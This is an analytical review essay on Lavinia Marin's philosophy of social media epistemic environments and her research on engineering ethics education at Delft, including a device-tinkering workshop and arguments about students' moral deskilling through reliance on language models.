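Marin submitted the article in August 2021 and the journal accepted it in July 2022, so the example describes Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The platform has been called X since July 2023. Paying subscribers can now write far more than the 280 characters Marin describes. They can also buy the check mark that once identified notable accounts, which is nearly the reverse of Marin's proposal for badges that users earn by being reliable. Community Notes, which Twitter was still piloting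 when Marin wrote, lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. This gives volunteers a skilled action to perform and careless posting at least one visible consequence. The endless feed and one-click repost remain, so Marin's worries about habit and sensitivity still apply, but the scores need to be reassessed.

### From one environment to many

In later work Marin became more cautious about calling platforms hostile. Marin (2024), in *A Place of very Arduous interfaces*, argues that platforms harm some users' thinking while others learn from them, and that a design that exploits people's attention does not automatically damage their knowledge. A platform also contains many epistemic environments, each with its own norms. Marin therefore examines epistemic interfaces, which are the people, institutions or technical systems that carry information or knowledge from one environment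 to another.

A teacher who explains evolution to sceptical parents is such an interface. So is ChatGPT for people who rely on it as an expert, though Marin considers it faulty because it does not show where its answers come from. An interface works well if something valuable passes from one environment to the other and the people involved can still flourish as knowers. For example, someone caring for a patient at home may notice that something is wrong and tell the medical staff. If the staff translate the remark into clinical terms and act on it, the two environments have connected, even though the carer knows no medicine. Echo chambers fail because they let too little in. Other communities let in so much that their members can no longer tell what is valuable.

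Marin hopes to find norms for these crossings without imposing one community's standards on another. This seems unlikely to work for the hardest cases. Marin reasonably says that an echo chamber's insights about vaccines have no value outside it, but that judgement depends on the outside world's standards of evidence.

In the same article, Marin raises an objection from Boaz Miller and Isaac Record, who argue that users are responsible for mistaken beliefs they pick up passively online, or at least for entering an environment that misleads them. She calls the objection relevant but does not answer it for lack of space. Elsewhere she gives users a good deal of responsibility, including the duty to explain their shares and to build good habits. But she does not explain how much responsibility users still have when a company has designed the environment to make those habits difficult.

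In *Hic sunt leones*, which appeared online in 2024, Marin and Vică looked at the rules of platforms. They discuss "missed interactions", in which users talk past each other because they are playing different language games. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, current online institutions cannot create common meanings because they were not set up to handle so many ways of using language. Marin and Vică propose user orientation as a principle for designing new institutions.

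In *Becoming oneself online*, Marin (2025) extends the argument from what people know to who they become. Platforms can push users into experiences that transform them, and it is hard to say what is wrong with this if the transformed person approves of the result. Marin proposes judging the environment as well as the person, by asking how it responds when someone adapts to it. She applies this test to self-radicalisation, the acquisition of habits, and identities that become rigid.

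### Asking users about well-being

Most of this work is conceptual. The 2026 study by Figueroa and colleagues is an exception, though it is about mental well-being rather than critical thinking. It grew out of the same project as Jaff's master's thesis, *From Scroll to Soul*, for which Marin was second supervisor. The researchers applied value sensitive design, a method for building moral values into a technology, to existing platforms.

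The researchers began with a published review that divides mental well-being into 24 conceptions, such as autonomy and connectedness. Between September 2023 and February 2024, Jaff interviewed six experts and held a focus group with six regular social media users, whose average age was 24. The group discussed Dime, a new platform whose founders promote it as good for well-being. The researchers then coded the transcripts and translated the values they found into norms, and the norms into design features.

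They identified 13 conceptions, six of which matched the review. Participants mentioned connection most often. The young users talked more about control and authenticity, while the experts talked more about reflection. Values tended to clash when a platform supported one value but not another that it depends on. For instance, people want to connect, but they post what will earn likes, which makes the connection less authentic. One participant had favourite photographs that were not "Instagram worthy".

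The proposals include adjustable recommendations, reminders that users can choose and write themselves, and fewer beauty filters. The researchers also considered hiding the number of likes, although the focus group did not think likes were harmful in themselves. The researchers present these changes as an alternative to banning teenagers from social media, as Australia has done for under-16s.

The results give some support to Marin's earlier complaint about personalisation. Participants said that they did not understand how the algorithm chose what they saw and could not adjust it, and some were confused about which information was true. But the participants were six young adults, four of them university students, so the results cannot be generalised to the teenagers whom the bans affect. One of the experts was also a co-founder of Dime. The authors acknowledge that the sample was small and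 highly educated, and they have not yet tested whether any of the proposed features improves well-being.

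## How does Marin think engineers should learn ethics, and what does AI change?

The changes Marin wants on social media depend on designers who notice how their choices affect users, and her second line of research is about how engineering students learn to notice such effects. She and her colleagues at Delft want students to practise ethics by handling objects, talking with one another and listening to the people who will use their designs. In a 2025 chapter, Marin and Steffen Steinert also defend the ordinary essay. They fear that students who leave their writing to large language models will not develop moral skills.

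### COMET and open teaching materials

Most of this research belongs to COMET (Comprehensive Ethics Teaching for Engineering and Design students). Marin and Janna van Grunsven have worked on all three rounds, with funding from the engineering education centre of the four Dutch technical universities. According to TU Delft's *COMET (4TU.CEE project)*, the first round ran from 2019 to 2021. Marin, van Grunsven and Taylor Stone reviewed twenty years of ethics teaching at Delft and studied how to teach students to be morally sensitive and to anticipate a technology's effects. *How to Teach Engineering Ethics?* (van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues, 2021) links the teaching at Delft to the section's own research on responsible innovation. In the second round (2021–2022), Trijsje Franssen and Andrea Gammon joined, and the team turned to learning through experience. The third round (2023–2025) produced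 four hands-on exercises and a workshop, according to 4TU's *Innovations of Lavinia Marin*.

4TU's *Project introduction and background information* describes the main applicant for the third round as an engineer and a philosopher of education. That description fits Marin and would explain the engineer's title on her Delft profile.

Bachelor's students at Delft study ethics in short sessions spread over the curriculum, while master's students take separate ethics courses. Engelsman (2024) reports in *Embodied ethics education for engineers* that Marin approves of this arrangement because students need some maturity for ethical problems but should see early on that engineers teach ethics too. One of the new exercises, by Aafke Fraaije, sends students around the campus to find art related to climate change or energy. In Marin's exercise, students write science fiction.

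The team wants other teachers to adapt this material. OERSI's *Tinkering with healthcare technologies* offers one exercise under a licence that lets anyone reuse and change it. Marin has also written about the obstacles to publishing open ethics materials at university level, drawing on the 4TU project Ethics Education for Engineers. One obstacle was making ethics modules suit students with empirical training.

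### Caring for people one never meets

Moral sensitivity is a very common aim of engineering ethics courses. A review of 26 articles on American teaching found it, or ethical awareness, among the goals in 25. *How Engineers Can Care from a Distance* (van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues, 2023) objects to a prominent account of moral sensitivity, which Kathryn Weaver and Carl Mitcham developed with nurses in mind and then extended to engineers.

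On that account, moral sensitivity has three parts. First, a cue interrupts routine work with a "gut level jolt". The professional then imagines the patient's situation, and finally considers their own possible biases and professional codes alongside the views of everyone involved. Each part corrects the others, since a jolt can mislead, empathy can be partial and a code can favour the powerful.

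This describes nursing well. In one ethnographic study, a newly qualified Norwegian nurse whispers to a pregnant woman with severe sickness, watches her face while checking the drip, and helps her take a small sip of water. Engineers seldom have such a person in front of them. In Louis Bucciarelli's description of an engineering firm, people run computer analyses, phone subcontractors and bicker with colleagues, but the public that will depend on their work is absent. Engineers also couldn't design a bridge around the particular needs of each person who will cross it.

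Van Grunsven and colleagues add that many students absorb an "ideology of neutrality", the belief that technology has no values built into it, that engineering merely applies science, and that emotions get in the way. An engineer who ignores the public can then still seem good at the job, in a way that a nurse who ignores patients cannot.

The authors therefore propose two forms of care for engineers. In *generalised care*, a few people stand for a larger group. Engineers failed at this when they built communication devices for non-speaking children without asking children which symbols they needed. Students can practise it through role-play and meetings with stakeholders. *Universalised care* responds to everyone's dependence on technology that works. Maintaining a bridge, for example, is a way of caring for strangers. By this standard, software engineers who exploited people's dependence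 on Facebook and Instagram were bad engineers, however skilled. To teach this, the authors suggest a "value genealogy", in which students trace how engineers have understood their profession over time and find care in its history.

The contrast with nursing is convincing, but universalised care gives an engineer little guidance. Everyone depends on technology, which is a reason to keep it working but doesn't help an engineer see whose needs a design has overlooked. *Bridge building with heart*, a later article on engineering ethics education, raises a related problem. It seems desirable for engineers to engage emotionally with remote problems, but it is unclear how they could. The authors also overstate the evidence on maintenance. They write that over 70% of trained engineers will spend their careers on it, but the figure in their footnote is the share of software budgets spent on maintenance.

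Marin has also applied moral sensitivity to environmental problems. In *Learning to Reframe Problems Through Moral Sensitivity and Critical Thinking*, Gammon and Marin (2022) argue that engineers tend to treat social problems as technical ones, and that these two skills can help students describe a problem differently before they try to solve it.

### Rebuilding a healthcare device

The team tested its ideas in autumn 2021 in a workshop with 194 students from three Delft courses. Van Grunsven, Franssen and colleagues (2024, *Tinkering with Technology*) wanted to offer students who struggle with lectures and essays another way into ethics. They also wanted students to notice ableism, the assumption built into many devices that disabled people's lives consist mainly of loss.

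The idea came from Sue Austin, an artist who turned her wheelchair into a diving device and filmed herself floating over coral. The chair gave her a sense of freedom, though strangers had seen it as a sign of limitation. Students watched her talk and read work by disability scholars who reject the idea of engineers as rescuers. They also had to consult users of their chosen device, in person or through blogs and films.

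In the workshop, groups of four to six each chose one of 15 devices, including hearing aids, a walking cane and a picture phone for people with dementia. They examined the device and spent 45 minutes altering it with scrap materials. Then they exchanged criticism with another group, altered the device again and later presented the result. One group decorated a hearing aid and asked why it carries a stigma when wireless earphones do not. Another removed buttons from the picture phone after calling a student's mother, who worked with Alzheimer's patients.

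The researchers combined an anonymous survey, three interviews, the teachers' impressions and observations by Marin and Franssen. Of the 54 students who answered the survey, 85% agreed that new ideas for the device had emerged through the tinkering, and 67% that handling it had raised ethical considerations their group had missed before. Most called the workshop the most memorable part of the course, but they disagreed about whether it had taught them anything extra.

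These results are encouraging for a pilot, though the 67% is only about 36 students, less than a fifth of those who took part. Students who liked the workshop may also have been more willing to answer. The study had no control group, so it cannot show that students learned more than they would have from an essay on the same material.

### The claim about neurodivergent students

At least 10% of Delft's students report a disability, and the true share may be as high as 30%. Many of them have ADHD, autism or dyslexia. Van Grunsven and colleagues cite research suggesting that many dyslexic and some autistic students do better with visual and spatial tasks, and that students with ADHD may benefit from tasks that call for many different ideas. Teaching that consists only of lectures, texts and essays could therefore exclude these students.

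Students most often said they valued the workshop for being hands-on and not focused on reading or writing, which was one of the statements they could choose from. The authors take this as a sign that the workshop makes teaching more inclusive. But the survey covered students in general, and the authors acknowledge that a fuller answer would require interviews with neurodivergent students. The statement also combines two features of the workshop, so a student might have chosen it because they enjoy working with objects, not because they have difficulty with texts.

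### Imagining another person's life

The workshop's clearest failure was that many groups never consulted the people they were designing for, though part of their grade depended on it. They relied instead on what the authors call "armchair empathy". One group loaded a device for an older person with gadgets, contrary to what many older people say they want.

Van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues (2024) examine this failure in *4E cognition, moral imagination, and engineering ethics education*. If thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, as 4E cognition holds, then handling a walker should help students imagine how it could be different. They call this world-directed moral imagination. Person-directed moral imagination means entering into someone else's experience, and 4E cognition gives reason to doubt that people can do this well. The philosophers Clavel Vázquez and Clavel-Vázquez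 argue that each person's imagination depends on their own bodily history. The more another person's life differs from theirs, the less they can learn by imagining it, so they should listen to testimony instead.

The reply is that people cannot stop imagining one another, and need imagination to understand testimony. Disabled activists such as Austin ask others to do better at imagining their lives, which would make little sense if nobody could. Some of the distance between people comes from the built environment, which engineers can change. The paper's contribution statement credits this reply to van Grunsven alone, while Marin helped write the introduction and the account of the workshop.

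The reply shows that imagination and testimony belong together, but it offers engineers no reliable way to tell when they have imagined someone correctly. The authors accept that no one can fix the conditions for accuracy in advance. They do better with their practical suggestion that students first write down what they imagine and then compare it with what users say, so that they learn how much they got wrong. Marin's science fiction exercise may need a similar check. She praised the freedom it gives students, but the workshop had shown that imagination can go wrong when it has too few constraints.

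### Reflection through dialogue

Marin wrote one of her two chapters in the 2025 Routledge handbook with Yousef Jalali, Alexandra Morrison and Cristina Voinea. According to PhilPeople, they argue that exercises in ethical reflection need dialogue and should rest on "dialogism", the view that moral agents develop their own understanding through interactions with others. A student who writes a reflective report alone may only restate an opinion, with no other student to ask what it leaves out. A comment from an interviewee about the tinkering workshop supports this somewhat: without the group, "you stay in your own bubble". But similar students can share a bubble, so it matters who takes part.

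The other chapter, written with Qin Zhu and two more colleagues, presents a framework for comparing the purposes of engineering ethics education. It describes a tension between what this education ought to achieve and what is practical. Marin also lists a paper on teaching through stories, which borrows from courses for nurses and business students. Borrowing from nursing courses is compatible with the argument about care, because engineers can learn through a method used to teach nurses without adopting a nurse's relation to patients.

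### What language models take away

In *Ctrl+ Ethics* (2025), Marin and Steinert observe that students in professional ethics courses increasingly use language models to help write argumentative essays. They argue that writing such essays shapes the moral skills of future professionals, including moral sensitivity and imagination. People develop these skills through effort, and language models undermine that effort. Students who rely too much on the models therefore risk moral deskilling, which means losing moral skills or never acquiring them because a technology has removed the practice that builds them.

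Santa Clara University's *Artificial intelligence, decision making, and moral deskilling* compares moral deskilling to the situation of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and lacks the skill to take over in an emergency. The philosopher Charles Ess distinguishes deskilling from "no-skilling", in which people lose the opportunity to acquire a skill in the first place. No-skilling is the greater danger for students because they are still learning.

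The argument depends most on the claim that essays train moral skills. Arguing for a position requires a student to weigh reasons and answer objections. It less obviously trains moral sensitivity, because a teacher who sets an essay on the ethics of facial recognition has already pointed out the moral question. Marin's own work in COMET adds to the doubt, because she recommended there that students use their bodies and interact "rather than" write an essay or hold a debate. Essays and workshops may well train different skills, but nobody in the project has compared them.

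The argument also needs a way to decide how much reliance on a language model is too much. A model that corrects a student's grammar saves a different kind of effort than one that supplies the objections and replies. In *What does "delegation" mean in LLM use*, Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgement and control over knowledge the user keeps, and warns that some delegation threatens to become "moral abdication". By that standard, an ethics student could let a model correct spelling but would still have to choose which considerations matter.

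### Individual habits or institutions?

Marin and Steinert are concerned with the skills of individual students. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing moral traits. If so, even engineers who wrote every essay themselves could do little at a company that had left safety decisions to software. Hovd's argument suggests that better essays would not remove the main danger, but it does not refute Marin and Steinert's, since students may still lose something by not writing.

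In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) connects the two concerns. People acquire skills slowly, by practising with others who teach them why the skill is worth having. Ferdman argues that expecting individuals to resist convenient tools by willpower is unrealistic, so societies have a duty to provide surroundings where people can develop their abilities. Ferdman cites Marin and Steinert among those who have warned about deskilling, and Marin makes a similar argument about social media. For ethics courses, this argument shifts some responsibility from students to universities, which decide how to set and supervise written work.

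Voinea, Mann and colleagues are more hopeful in *The calculator analogy*. They compare language models with the calculators that entered classrooms in the 1970s, and find the comparison useful but insufficient because the two technologies affect learning differently. For instance, a calculator's user still has to decide which sum to do, while a language model can also choose the question and the argument. The researchers want students to develop patience, vigilance and humility, and want designers to help by building in reflective questions.

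This answer is plausible for students who already have some of those virtues. Beginners may need practice in arguing before they can tell when a model's argument is poor, which is close to Marin and Steinert's concern. The virtues are also epistemic, so they would help a student check an answer but not necessarily notice who might be harmed.

### Evidence on moral skills and on learning

Most of the evidence is about thinking and learning in general. Ferdman refers to growing evidence that relying too much on AI erodes critical thinking, decision-making and analytical reasoning. The works cited include a systematic review on students who over-rely on AI dialogue systems, and a survey in which knowledge workers reported making less cognitive effort. This fits Marin and Steinert's claim about effort, but it does not establish the same for moral sensitivity. Justice Everywhere's *What we train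 need not be the same as what we assess* discusses research on "cognitive debt", which is also about general thinking abilities.

Evidence on moral skills is scarcer and less direct. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* draws on research suggesting that employees may lose some ethical competency when digital nudges steer their choices. But that research concerns workplace prompts to act, not systems that write essays. Ferdman also lists weaker ethical sensitivity and moral judgement among the effects of relying on AI in healthcare. However, Ferdman cites three works for the whole list, including a study of doctors performing colonoscopies, so it is unclear from the citation how strong the evidence is for the moral effects.

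In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that artificial moral advisers risk weakening people's moral skills, but argue that they can improve people by inspiring them to act morally instead of merely telling them how to act. A language model that questioned a student's draft would be closer to that kind of adviser than one that wrote the essay.

Teachers could also move more of the work into the classroom. The Justice Everywhere post argues that assigning take-home essays in effect encourages students to use language models. Hands-on exercises like the tinkering workshop are harder to hand over to a machine, but in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, students skipped the consultation they had to do beforehand. They could now ask a chatbot to describe life with a walking aid instead of relying on their own armchair empathy. Van Grunsven and colleagues propose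 a separate class in which students present, for a grade, what real users told them, which would make this shortcut harder to hide.
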